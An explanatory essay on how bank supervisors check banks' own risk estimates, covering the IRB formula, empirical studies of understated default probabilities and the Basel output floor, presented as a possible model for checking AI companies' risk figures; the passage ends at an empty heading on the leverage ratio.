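# Bank Output Floors and Supervisory Stress Tests as Models for Checking AI Risk Figures

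## How do a bank's own risk estimates set the capital it must hold?

A company that builds an advanced AI system usually knows more about the system's dangers than outsiders do, and it gains from a low estimate of them, which supports an earlier release with fewer safeguards. Large banks have had the same conflict of interest since the 1990s, because they estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. People concerned with AI risk look at what bank supervisors did because supervisors have had about thirty years to find ways of checking such estimates.

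### Capital, risk weights and the capital ratio

A bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money, mainly deposits. The rest is capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. If a bank owns loans and securities worth 1,000 and shareholders provided 40 of that, the assets can lose 40 in value before the bank owes more than it owns. A bank "holds" capital by funding itself with shares and retained profits instead of debt, not by keeping cash in a vault. Governments regulate how much capital banks must hold, and the legal scholar Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, gives two reasons: taxpayers may have to pay for a bailout, and a failing bank's losses can spread through the wider economy.

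The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards, which each country must then put into its own law. Under these standards, the capital a bank must hold depends on what it owns. Each exposure (a loan, bond or other claim on which the bank could lose money) has a risk weight, a percentage that reflects its risk. The bank multiplies each exposure by its risk weight and adds up the results. It then adds amounts for trading losses (market risk) and for fraud, fines and failed systems (operational risk). The total is its risk-weighted assets, or RWA. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) defines the capital ratio as regulatory capital divided by RWA.

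The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets three minimums that apply at once. Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which consists of common shares and retained earnings, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets (RWA). Tier 1 capital, which adds instruments with no fixed maturity, must reach 6%. Total capital, which also counts subordinated debt and general loan-loss reserves, must reach 8%. Additional buffers raise the actual requirements above these minimums.

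A small balance sheet with invented amounts shows the arithmetic. The risk weights come from the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, and the example leaves out market and operational risk.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | RWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds rated AAA | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Long-term loans to a bank rated A | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Mortgages for 60–80% of the home's value | 500 | 30% | 150 |
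| Consumer loans | 160 | 75% | 120 |
| Listed shares | 40 | 250% | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 400 |

This bank needs at least 18 of CET1, 24 of Tier 1 and 32 of total capital. If it has 40, all of it CET1, its capital ratio is 10%, although shareholders have funded only 4% of its assets.

### Who chooses the weights

The regulator chose every weight in that table. This is called the standardized approach, and most banks in the world use it. For an ordinary home loan, the weight depends on the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan divided by the value of the home. The weight starts at 20% for a loan of up to half the home's value and rises in six steps to 70% for a loan larger than the home is worth. A loan qualifies for these weights only if the lender has checked that the borrower can repay it. Qualifying loans with the same loan-to-value ratio get the same weight, even if one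 borrower has a far better payment record than another.

The alternative is for the bank to use its own internal model, once its supervisor has approved it. For credit risk, the rules allow this only in a restricted form called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which the bank estimates the inputs and a Basel formula turns them into a risk weight. The main inputs are the probability that a borrower defaults within a year (PD), the share of the exposure that the bank would then lose (loss given default, or LGD), and the amount outstanding when the borrower defaults (exposure at default, or EAD). For some corporate loans, a bank may estimate only the PD and take the other inputs from the regulator. For mortgages, a bank that uses the IRB approach must estimate all three.

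A bank cannot choose its estimates freely. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee and publishes its rulebook, sets out the conditions for using the approach in eleven sections, including ones on rating system design, corporate governance, risk quantification and the validation of estimates. The bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates an average default rate for each grade, but the number used in the formula is still the bank's own.

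### The formula for a mortgage

For a residential mortgage that is not in default, the capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is:

K = LGD × N[ G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999) ] − PD × LGD

and RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* defines N as the standard normal distribution function. It converts a distance from the average, in standard deviations, into the probability of landing below that point. G is its inverse and converts a probability back into a distance.

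The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the symbols. It starts from the economist Robert Merton's 1974 model of default, in which a borrower defaults if their assets are worth less than they owe at the end of the year. G(PD) gives that threshold, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the average outcome when the PD is 1%.

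R is the correlation, the degree to which borrowers' fortunes move together with the state of the economy. When R is higher, losses in bad years are larger. The Committee set R at 0.15 for mortgages. If R were zero, borrowers in a large portfolio would default at the same rate every year, K would be zero, and the bank could cover its losses from interest income alone.

G(0.999), which equals 3.09, represents a year so bad for the economy that a worse one should come once in a thousand years. This is the 99.9% confidence level. The expression inside N[ ] moves the default threshold to where it would lie in such a year, and N converts it into the share of borrowers who would then default. Multiplying by LGD gives the loss. The last term, PD × LGD, subtracts the expected loss, the average yearly loss that a bank should cover through its interest rates and provisions. The remainder is the unexpected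 loss, which capital exists to absorb. The factor 12.5 is the reciprocal of 8%, so a total capital requirement of 8% of RWA recovers K.

The thousand-year figure deserves some caution because nobody has a thousand years of mortgage data. It follows from the assumption that the ups and downs of the economy fit a normal distribution. The Committee also chose such a high level to protect against errors in banks' own estimates of PD, LGD and EAD. This margin should work reasonably well against honest errors, which can be too high or too low, but it gives less protection if the errors are all in the same direction.

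Even the regulator's parameters depend partly on the banks' own figures. To set the mortgage correlation, R, the Committee took the capital figures that large international banks had calculated for themselves, along with loss data from supervisors, and worked backwards to the value that would roughly reproduce them.

The formula converts an average PD into a bad-year PD. The Committee considered a similar conversion for LGD, since house prices tend to fall when defaults rise, but decided that banks' methods for estimating LGD were still changing too much for a single formula. Instead, it asked banks to apply the stress themselves and report an LGD that already reflects a downturn.

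### One loan, two estimates

Suppose a bank holds a mortgage of 100 with a loss given default (LGD) of 20%. Its model could put the borrower in a grade with a probability of default (PD) of 1% or 0.5%. Among a thousand such borrowers, the two estimates differ by five defaults a year.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| G(PD) | −2.326 | −2.576 |
| Divided by √0.85 | −2.523 | −2.794 |
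| Plus √(0.15 / 0.85) × 3.090, or 1.298 | −1.225 | −1.496 |
| N of that: defaults in the bad year | 11.03% | 6.74% |
| Times LGD of 20% | 2.205% | 1.347% |
| Minus PD × LGD | 0.200% | 0.100% |
| K | 2.005% | 1.247% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 25.1% | 15.6% |

Published tables provide a check on these risk weights. OSFI's *Credit Risk* (2025), the Canadian bank supervisor's rules for this calculation, gives mortgage weights of 31.33% and 19.49% for the same two PDs at an LGD of 25%. The formula multiplies by LGD, so the weights at the 20% LGD used here are four fifths of those figures, or 25.1% and 15.6%. The curve has not changed in two decades, since *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of an annex to the Basel II rules, also lists 31.33% and 19.49%.

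The lower estimate cuts the loan's minimum total capital by 0.76, or 38%, from 2.01 to 1.25. The CET1 part of the minimum falls from 1.13 to 0.70. On ten billion of such loans, the bank would need 76 million less total capital. If the loan were, say, 77% of the home's value, the regulator's table would give a risk weight of 30% and minimum total capital of 2.40. At an LGD of 20%, the formula gives the same capital when the PD is about 1.3%, so with any lower PD estimate the bank needs less capital than under the table.

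Halving the PD reduced required capital by 38%, because the share of borrowers who default in the bad year falls more slowly than the average default rate. Halving the LGD would reduce it by exactly half. The LGD thus has the more direct effect on capital, and the Committee left its downturn adjustment to the banks.

If the bank's model gives the 500 of mortgages in the balance sheet above an average weight of 15.6% instead of 30%, their RWA drops from 150 to 78 and total RWA from 400 to 328. The capital ratio rises from 10% to 12.2%, although the bank holds the same loans and the same capital. The example assumes a favorable model, but the direction is typical. The Council of the EU (2023), in its text of the Union's new capital rules, noted that internal models on average produce lower requirements than the standardized approaches for the same exposures. The lower figure may be the correct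 one if the regulator's weights are too cautious for those loans.

Supervisors can raise risk weights through the terms they control. In Canada, OSFI raises R from 0.15 to 0.22 for certain mortgages, such as those where repayment depends on rent from the property or where the lender has not met OSFI's underwriting guideline. That change alone raises the weight of the loan with a PD of 1% from 25.1% to 37.6%. For one group, variable-rate loans whose fixed payments no longer cover the interest, a bank can avoid the increase if it satisfies OSFI that its own estimates already account for the risk at least as conservatively.

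### How models entered the rules

Basel I, the first Basel Accord, was published in 1988 and used no models. It gave each credit exposure one of four fixed weights, 0%, 20%, 50% or 100%, and required capital of 8% of the weighted total. A home mortgage was weighted at 50% and a loan to a company at 100%, whoever the borrower was.

During the 1990s large banks developed their own statistical models, at first to decide how to price risk and which business lines earned enough for the risk they took. In 1996 the Committee amended the Accord to cover market risk and let banks calculate the capital required for it with value-at-risk models, which estimate the loss that a trading portfolio has only a small chance of exceeding. According to Weber, the Committee did this because banks' trading had become too complex for a regulator to capture in a table, and the banks already had tools for measuring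 it.

The Committee was more careful with loans, which came next. It put a proposal out for comment in January 2001, with a supporting document, the Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), and issued the final framework, Basel II, in June 2004. The Committee fed banks' estimates for individual loans into its own formula rather than letting banks use their complete models of a loan portfolio. It required the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, not on the rest of the portfolio, because anything else would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. As a result, the formula does not account for whether a portfolio is well spread or concentrated. The Committee calibrated it to well-diversified banks and left the others to the judgment of their supervisors.

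Basel II went further for operational risk and let banks model the whole requirement. The 2017 reforms withdrew that option, set minimum values for PD and other inputs to the IRB approach, and added the output floor, which limits how far a bank's total RWA may fall below the standardized figure.

### The case for letting banks estimate

The argument for internal models starts from the fact that a bank knows more about its borrowers than a supervisor does. A bank sees its customer's salary arrive, notices a missed payment within days, and has years of records on what it recovered from repossessed homes. No supervisor could collect all this loan by loan. Weber criticizes how the approach turned out but still treats it as a credible attempt to bridge the gap between what firms and regulators know about the firms' risks. In the 2017 document that restricted internal models, the Basel Committee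 still held that they should measure risk more accurately than the standardized approaches.

Flat weights also give banks an incentive to make riskier loans. Suppose two companies each want to borrow 100, one with a PD of 0.05% and the other with a PD of 5%, both with an LGD of 40%. Under Basel I, either loan required 8 of capital. If the safe company pays 4% interest and the risky one 8%, then after average losses (0.02 and 2.00) and before funding costs, the bank earns about 4 on the first loan and 6 on the second for the same capital. Researchers never clearly established how far banks acted on this incentive under Basel I. The IRB approach reverses the incentive. In OSFI's table, the safe loan has a weight of 17.47% and the risky one 133.20%, so the bank needs 1.4 of capital for the first and 10.7 for the second.

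The current standardized approach has narrowed this advantage for mortgages by using six risk weights where Basel I used one. Within each loan-to-value band, a lender still gains by choosing the borrowers who pay the most interest. A table of weights detailed enough to prevent this would require most of the information that only the bank has.

The same information gap makes the estimates hard to check, because a supervisor who cannot measure the risk without the bank's model is poorly placed to notice when the model's estimate is too low. Weber concludes that this arrangement left regulators open to capture by the firms they oversaw. The Basel Committee knew from the start that banks had an incentive to minimize the capital they hold. It wrote in 2005 that doing so frees resources for profitable investments. Its safeguards at the time were the supervisor's approval of each model and the margin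 in the 99.9% confidence level.

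## Do banks understate risk when a lower estimate saves them capital?

Two banks that lend to the same company should report about the same probability of default (PD) for it. A PD describes the company rather than the loan, and loan contracts commonly include a clause that puts a borrower in default on all its loans if it defaults on one. Supervisors and economists can therefore check banks' models without knowing the true risk, by comparing their estimates for the same borrower. If the estimates differ, at least one is wrong, and honest error becomes a less likely explanation when the low estimates come mostly from the banks that gain most from them.

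### How far estimates for the same borrower differ

For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions reported their risk estimates for a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The Committee called this list a hypothetical portfolio because it chose the type of loan to each borrower, usually unsecured, and left out the amounts. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers to which it had an actual exposure, so its answers should match the estimates it used to calculate capital.

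The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky each one was. For many governments, the middle half of the LGD estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. A bank that assumes an LGD of 45% needs three times the capital of one that assumes 15%. When the Committee gave every bank the median LGD, the spread in risk weights shrank by about 70% for governments and about a third for companies. Using the median PD instead had a smaller effect.

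The Committee then assumed that each bank had a capital ratio of 10% and recalculated the ratio with median risk weights for these three groups of borrowers. It stayed between 9% and 11% for 22 of the 32 banks. It fell by more than one percentage point for only two banks, to as low as 7.8%, and rose by more than one point for the other eight, to as high as 11.8%, which means those eight had been more cautious than the median. Because the median also comes from the banks, the test would not detect an understatement that all of them shared.

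Differences between whole banks are much larger. In supervisory data on 67 banks, the average risk weight for credit ranged from 11% to 62%. A bank with many mortgages will have a lower average than one that lends mainly to companies, and by one of the Committee's measures, the mix of loan types explained about half of the variation. The Committee tentatively divided the rest about equally between real differences in risk within each type and differences in how banks and supervisors measure that risk. Overall, it attributed up to three quarters of the variation to real risk.

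Banks are not responsible for all of the remaining quarter. For example, national rules differ on what counts as a default. About half of the jurisdictions used an option to let some borrowers, such as households, fall up to 180 days behind on payments, instead of 90, before counting as in default. The models also didn't always give a lower figure than the standardized approach. For loans to governments, the models of 20 banks produced higher risk weights on average.

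The Basel Committee (2013) had run a similar exercise a few months earlier, in which 15 banks applied their models to hypothetical trading portfolios. The spread for loans was about as wide as that for trading.

Other comparisons suggest that much of the disagreement is honest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, examined loans that nine large US banks had in common. The PDs differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Consistent gaps were more common for LGD. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that interest rates were higher on loans where the lenders' PDs differed more, even after adjusting for borrower and loan risk. Lenders seem to charge for the uncertainty, which they would have no reason to do if their estimates differed only in regulatory reports. The study also traces part of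 the disagreement to banks' incentives and private information.

### Why defaults are a poor check on safe loans

The obvious way to check a PD is backtesting, which compares the number of defaults with the number predicted. This works well for mortgages. If a bank reports a PD of 0.5% for 10,000 borrowers and the true figure is 1%, about 100 of them default in a year instead of the predicted 50. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap in an ordinary year.

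Backtesting works badly for loans to governments, banks and large companies, because these borrowers rarely default. Supervisors call such loans low-default portfolios. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.05% for 1,000 large companies and the true figure is twice that. The bank has predicted an average of one default every two years, but the true average is one every year. In 37% of years there will be none.

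Even with five years of data, a supervisor would probably miss the understatement. Over that period, the bank's figure implies 2.5 defaults and the true figure implies 5. To keep the chance of wrongly accusing an honest bank below one in twenty, the supervisor can object only after at least six defaults, and would then catch this bank only 38% of the time. Even that figure assumes that companies default independently. In reality defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank can blame a high count on a bad year, and a low count over a few good years is weak evidence that its estimate is right.

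LGD is even harder to check, because a bank learns about it only from loans that default, and recovering the money can take years. Supervisors visited 12 of the 32 banks in the 2013 exercise and found that many had more data on defaults by small firms than by large ones, and some could not separate the two. Two banks had used data that left out the most recent financial crisis. Judgment played a large part in the estimates for governments, and the Basel Committee found that it raised some estimates and lowered others. That pattern fits sparse data better than a deliberate effort to save capital.

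### Do estimates drop when they count toward capital?

Deliberate bias is easier to detect when a bank has also estimated the risk of loans for which a low figure gained it nothing. Such loans existed in Germany after it introduced Basel II in 2007. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied company loans by the 45 German banks that chose the IRB approach. These banks moved their portfolios to IRB one at a time, as the supervisor approved the model for each. They also reported PDs for the portfolios they had not yet moved, but those PDs did not affect capital. The German central bank recorded the PDs and the later defaults for loans of at least €1.5 million.

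| Company loans, 2008–2012 | PD affected capital | PD did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The two groups of loans could have gone to different kinds of borrowers, so the economists also compared PDs for the same company in the same year. PDs that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a loan with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting the difference would raise the required capital from 5.19% of the unsecured amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

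The recession that began in 2008 does not fully explain why PDs were too low for loans where they affected capital. A model built on earlier, better years will predict too few defaults in a recession, even if the bank isn't trying to understate risk. But the same banks' PDs for their other loans were about right in 2008 and somewhat too high afterwards. The recession did affect the size of the shortfall. Where PDs affected capital, they were below actual default rates by 1.5 percentage points in 2008 but by only 0.3 points in 2010. By then, most of the difference between the two groups came from overestimates for the loans whose PDs did not affect capital.

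The order in which supervisors approved the models cannot easily explain the result either. Banks started with the portfolios for which they had the most data. The approved models were better at predicting which borrowers would default, so the average level of their estimates should also have been more accurate, not less.

Behn and colleagues then divided the loans under the IRB approach into four equal groups by reported PD. The last two columns show the capital required for each 100 of unsecured lending.

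| Reported PD | Actual defaults divided by reported PD | Capital using reported PD | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Banks understated risk most for the loans that looked safest, where a small cut in the PD saves the most capital. Random error would produce some of this pattern, because loans whose risk a bank underestimates tend to end up in the group with the lowest PDs. But random error should also make PDs too high in the highest group, and actual defaults there still exceeded the prediction by about a fifth.

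Across all four groups, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest-looking quarter of the loans accounts for €24.4 billion of that. Since the calculation uses the same four groups, the total probably includes some accidental error as well.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew they were understating risk. They charged more for the loans to which they assigned lower PDs, even when lending to the same company in the same year. This evidence is limited, because the economists had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 observations. Interest rates also depend on more than the average chance of default. For example, a lender may charge extra for loans that tend to default together in recessions. Behn and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the higher rates, because the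 loans under the IRB approach defaulted more often in both the downturn and the recovery, by a fairly constant margin.

The paper also discusses how banks could understate risk without meaning to. Suppose every bank's model is right on average but makes mistakes about individual companies. A company will tend to borrow from the bank that rates it most favorably, so each bank collects the customers its model is too optimistic about. Economists call this the winner's curse. It fits well with the finding that banks did not lower the PDs of existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and that risk was understated more among new loans. PDs for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the year before. The winner's curse fits the interest rates less well, because a bank that won a customer by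 rating it favorably should have offered it a lower interest rate.

Another possibility is that banks understated risk deliberately, which would also affect mainly new loans. Part of a rating depends on information that is hard to verify, such as the quality of a company's management, and a bank can leave out its doubts about this without changing the approved model. The economists conclude that banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not accuse them of fraud.

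### Do banks short of capital report less risk?

A low risk estimate does little for a bank with plenty of spare capital but may greatly benefit one close to its minimum. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used this difference to study syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Their data covered 14,870 US loans between 2010 and 2013, with probabilities of default (PDs) from 15 banks. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's PD was from the median.

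Banks with lower capital ratios reported lower probabilities of default. The estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%. On average, only 2.4 banks reported figures for each loan, so the benchmark rested on little data.

This could still be a difference of opinion, since a bank that sincerely sees little risk may both report low PDs and choose to operate with little capital. To rule out a permanent difference in outlook, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and the link between its capital ratio and its PDs remained. A bank's outlook can also change, but the link was stronger for loans to privately held companies, which outsiders know less about, and for loans that made up a larger share of the bank's portfolio. General optimism would not obviously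 produce either pattern.

The economists also looked at the interest rates on loans that the banks had arranged themselves. A bank that believes its PDs should use them to set its rates. The PDs of low-capital banks explained less of the variation in interest rates than those of high-capital banks did, so their reported estimates seem to have reflected less of what they knew. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version, reports the same findings.

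In the German data, banks with less capital also reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year. For loans from banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, the understatement disappeared and even reversed. Larger banks understated PDs less than smaller ones did.

The German study found that banks understated risk most on the safest loans, while the US study found the most understatement on riskier ones. Both teams explain their result by the Basel formula, in which each further increase in PD adds less capital. Behn and colleagues reason that banks will cut PDs on safe loans because a small cut saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos reason that a bank needs a larger cut on a risky loan to save the same amount. Both can be true, since a cut that is large in percentage points may be small in proportion to a high PD. But if the incentive to save capital can explain either pattern,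 neither is strong evidence that banks act on it, and the comparisons by capital ratio deserve more weight.

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) cover more countries in less detail. They followed 115 banks from 21 OECD countries and found that the ratio of RWA to total assets fell after a supervisor approved a bank's models. In their summary on VoxEU, a website for economic research, they give the period as 2004 to 2010.

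Required capital can fall after a bank's IRB approval for reasons other than understated risk. The Basel Committee designed the IRB approach to lower required capital slightly on average, as a reward for the cost of building the models. Banks also choose whether to apply, and a VoxEU article about lending to European companies notes that they are likely to do so only when they expect a substantial benefit. A bank may also have moved into safer assets, or its model may measure risk better than the old fixed weights.

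Mariathasan and Merrouche found that risk weights fell even after controlling for the types of assets the banks held. The fall was larger at weakly capitalized banks and in countries where the law gave supervisors less power. An earlier version, *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2013), found that it was also larger where supervisors oversaw many banks that used their own risk models. Better measurement should lower risk weights about equally under strong and weak supervisors, so these differences point to manipulation. But the study cannot show that any particular estimate was wrong, because it compares whole banks rather than loans to the same borrower.

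Banks' trading losses provide another, quicker test. If a bank's value-at-risk model gives the loss it should exceed on 1% of trading days, the bank should have two or three larger losses a year, and a supervisor can notice within months if there are more. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (2017) that banks had these larger losses more often when their equity was low. Behn and colleagues cite the paper as confirming their own findings in a different setting.

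This link, too, could arise even if every bank reports honestly, because a sudden market fall both reduces equity and causes losses beyond what the models predicted. The link is evidence of understatement only to the extent that it remains when comparing banks facing the same market conditions.

### What inspections found, and whether the gaps have narrowed

Supervisors had approved all the German models and missed the problem partly because they reviewed the models one at a time. The safest-looking quarter of the German loans contained nearly 60,000 observations from 45 banks. The reported PDs implied about 36 defaults among them, but about 315 occurred. A supervisor looking at one bank's model would have seen only a small part of this and, as in the example of the 1,000 companies, could easily have attributed the difference to chance. German supervisors also did not see the interest rates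 on individual loans, so they could not compare them with the PDs.

The European Central Bank (ECB) made a more direct inspection in 2013, when it reviewed the loans of 25 German banks that accounted for most of the observations in the study. Afterwards the banks had to add about €3 billion to their provisions for losses on company loans, or 0.5% of those exposures. Behn and colleagues report that the additions tended to be larger at banks with a greater share of loans under the IRB approach, with a correlation of 0.33. With so few banks, that correlation could be a coincidence.

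In 2017 the ECB began its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which sent inspectors into banks to check whether models it had inherited from national supervisors met the rules. The review involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. That is a lot of work, and it has to be repeated whenever banks change their models. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, has banks apply their models to common portfolios every year, much as the Basel Committee did in 2013, so supervisors can spot banks whose estimates are far from the rest.

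The German data end in 2012 and the US data in 2013, so neither study can show how much understatement remained after these checks and the minimum inputs of the 2017 reforms. A narrower spread in the EBA's comparisons would not show this either. Plosser and Santos warn that when supervisors compare banks with each other, a bank may report what it expects the others to report instead of what it believes. The Basel Committee similarly worried in 2013, when it considered publishing benchmarks for PD and LGD, that banks might treat them as safe figures to report and that RWA could fall overall. A bank can move toward the median by lowering a cautious estimate as well as raising an optimistic one, and most of the outliers in the 2013 exercise were cautious.

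## How does the output floor limit what internal models can save?

The output floor limits how far a bank's total RWA can fall below a total that the bank's own models cannot change. Unlike inspections and comparisons between banks, the floor does not test the models, so the supervisor doesn't have to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

### The rule and the Basel Committee's example

A bank with approved internal models calculates its RWA twice, once with the mix of methods it normally uses and once with standardized approaches only. Its capital requirements then depend on:

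RWA = max(M, 0.725 × S)

M, called the modeled total here, is the total from the bank's normal methods, including standardized figures for anything the bank does not model. S is the standardized total. When 0.725 × S is larger than M, the floor binds, meaning the bank's RWA is 0.725 × S instead of M.

The Basel Committee illustrates the rule with a bank that has three classes of loans and other assets. The last column is added here.

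| | Modeled (M) | Standardized (S) | M as a share of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset class A | 45 | 80 | 56% |
| Asset class B | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| Asset class C (not modeled) | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Operational risk (not modeled) | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Total | 76 | 140 | 54% |

The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. That is more than 76, so the bank must use 101.5 and its RWA rises by 25.5. At 8%, its minimum total capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12, an increase of 2.04, or about a third. The buffers above the minimum depend on the same RWA, so they rise too.

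Without the floor, internal models would cut this bank's RWA by 64, or 46% of the standardized total. With the floor, they cut it by 38.5, or 27.5%, which is the largest percentage cut any bank can get. The limit is looser for the items the bank models, because asset class C and operational risk count in full toward M but at only 72.5% toward the floor. The modeled items have a standardized total of 116, and they could fall to 77.5, or 67% of that, before the floor would bind.

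The Committee's stated purpose for the floor is to reduce excessive differences in RWA between banks and make their capital ratios easier to compare. If a second bank held the same assets and its models gave a total of 95, both banks would have to use 101.5. The floor removes the difference whether it came from understatement, honest disagreement or one bank having a better model.

### What the standardized total may include

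The limit would be weaker if banks could use their own models to calculate S, so the rules exclude the IRB approach, internal models for market risk and for the size of derivative exposures, and the version of the IRB approach for securitizations (securities backed by pools of loans). For ordinary loans, the bank must use the regulator's risk weights. For securitizations, it uses a regulatory formula or external ratings. If neither is available, it applies a risk weight of 1,250%, which at an 8% capital requirement means holding capital equal to the whole exposure.

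A bank may keep its normal method for a few items, including investments in funds. One permitted method for funds weights the assets a fund holds as if the bank owned them directly. A bank could bring IRB estimates back into the standardized total this way, so the rules ban the excluded models "directly or by cross reference".

### A limit on the total, not on each loan

In the Committee's example, the model for asset class B gives only 16% of the standardized figure. The rule does not require the bank to raise that number, because the floor applies to the total. Suppose the model for class A had given 72 instead of 45. The modeled total would then be 103, just above the floor of 101.5, so the floor would no longer bind, and class B would still count as 5. If the rule applied to each line separately, class B would count as 23.2 and the total would be 122.1.

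The small balance sheet from the first section gives a similar result. A favorable mortgage model reduced its RWA from 400 to 328, which is still above the floor of 290, so the floor has no effect. Because the bank models nothing else, the average mortgage weight could fall from 15.6% to 8% before the floor would bind.

The German company loans studied by Behn and colleagues illustrate how this could affect real understatement. Suppose a bank lends 100 to each of their four groups, from the lowest reported PDs to the highest, and the regulator's weight is 100% for every loan. The bank needs capital of 26.0 based on the reported PDs. The floor is 23.2, so it does not bind, although the actual default rates imply 37.6. If the bank instead lends only to the group with the lowest PDs, it needs 1.9 per 100 lent based on the reported PDs. The floor raises that to 5.8, close to the 6.1 implied by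 actual defaults. So the floor can correct most of an understatement if the bank specializes in the loans concerned, but can correct none of it if the bank also holds riskier loans.

Applying the floor to the total still has an advantage, because it lets some errors in the standardized weights cancel out. These weights are crude, and may be too high for some kinds of loan and too low for others. A floor on each loan would raise the requirement wherever the weight was too high but never lower it where the weight was too low.

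### What another loan costs once the floor binds

Suppose a bank adds a loan of size E, with a modeled weight of m and a standardized weight of s. The modeled total becomes M + mE, and the floor becomes 0.725 × (S + sE). If the floor binds both before and after the loan, the bank's RWA rises by:

0.725 × (S + sE) − 0.725 × S = 0.725 × sE

Another loan adds 72.5% of its standardized RWA, so the modeled weight m, the bank's own estimate of the loan's risk, no longer affects required capital.

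The table applies this to the loans of 100 from the first section. It assumes a standardized weight of 100% for both companies, as under Basel I, and shows the total capital required at 8%.

| Loan | Modeled weight | Standardized weight | Capital if the models determine RWA | Capital if the floor binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, PD of 0.5% | 15.6% | 30% | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| Mortgage, PD of 1% | 25.1% | 30% | 2.01 | 1.74 |
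| Company, PD of 0.05% | 17.5% | 100% | 1.40 | 5.80 |
| Company, PD of 5% | 133.2% | 100% | 10.66 | 5.80 |

Halving the PD of the mortgage no longer saves the bank any capital, so the bank has no reason to understate it. But the safe company now needs as much capital as the risky one, and the risky one pays more interest. This is the weakness of Basel I that the IRB approach was supposed to fix. For a bank at the floor, lending to the risky company requires about half the capital calculated by its own model.

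The bank can exploit this only up to a point, because risky loans raise the modeled total faster than the floor. In the Committee's example, the floor is 25.5 above the modeled total. Each 100 lent to companies with a PD of 5% adds 133.2 to the modeled total and 72.5 to the floor, so the gap closes after the bank lends about 42 to such companies. Beyond that amount, the bank's estimates affect its capital again.

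The floor also changes what a bank gains from an accurate model. The bank in the example could correct its estimates upward by up to 25.5 of RWA without needing more capital, so it has no capital incentive to understate risk within that range. It would also save no capital by spending money on better data that showed its loans to be safer than it thought. It would still have a commercial reason to build a good model, since it has to choose borrowers and set interest rates.

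A bank above the floor still has an incentive to understate risk. If the same bank's honest modeled total were 120, it could cut its estimates until the total reached the floor of 101.5 and save capital on the full 18.5. Further cuts would save nothing, so the floor caps the gain from understatement, but a bank whose honest total is well above the floor can still understate a good deal.

### Minimum inputs and withdrawn models

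The 2017 reforms also restricted the models directly. The minimum PD is 0.05% for most borrowers. The minimum LGD is 5% for mortgages and 25% for unsecured loans to companies, where the bank estimates LGD itself. Unlike the output floor, these minimums apply loan by loan, so a cautious estimate on one loan cannot offset a low estimate on another.

The minimum inputs are low, however, so they mainly rule out extreme estimates. A mortgage with both minimum values would have a risk weight of only 0.7% under the IRB formula. In the safest-looking quarter of the German company loans, banks reported an average PD of about 0.06%, while about 0.5% of the loans defaulted. A minimum PD of 0.05% would have closed little of that gap.

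The Basel Committee also restricted or removed the use of internal models for some assets. Banks may no longer use any IRB approach for shares. For loans to banks, other financial institutions and companies in groups with revenue above €500 million, they may still estimate the PD but must use the regulator's LGD. The Committee explained that some assets, such as low-default exposures, cannot be modeled reliably, which is consistent with how hard they are to backtest. The change did not affect loans to governments.

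Banks can still estimate all the inputs for mortgages and other household loans. National regulators may be stricter, and a country that allows no internal models still complies with the Basel standards.

### The leverage ratio

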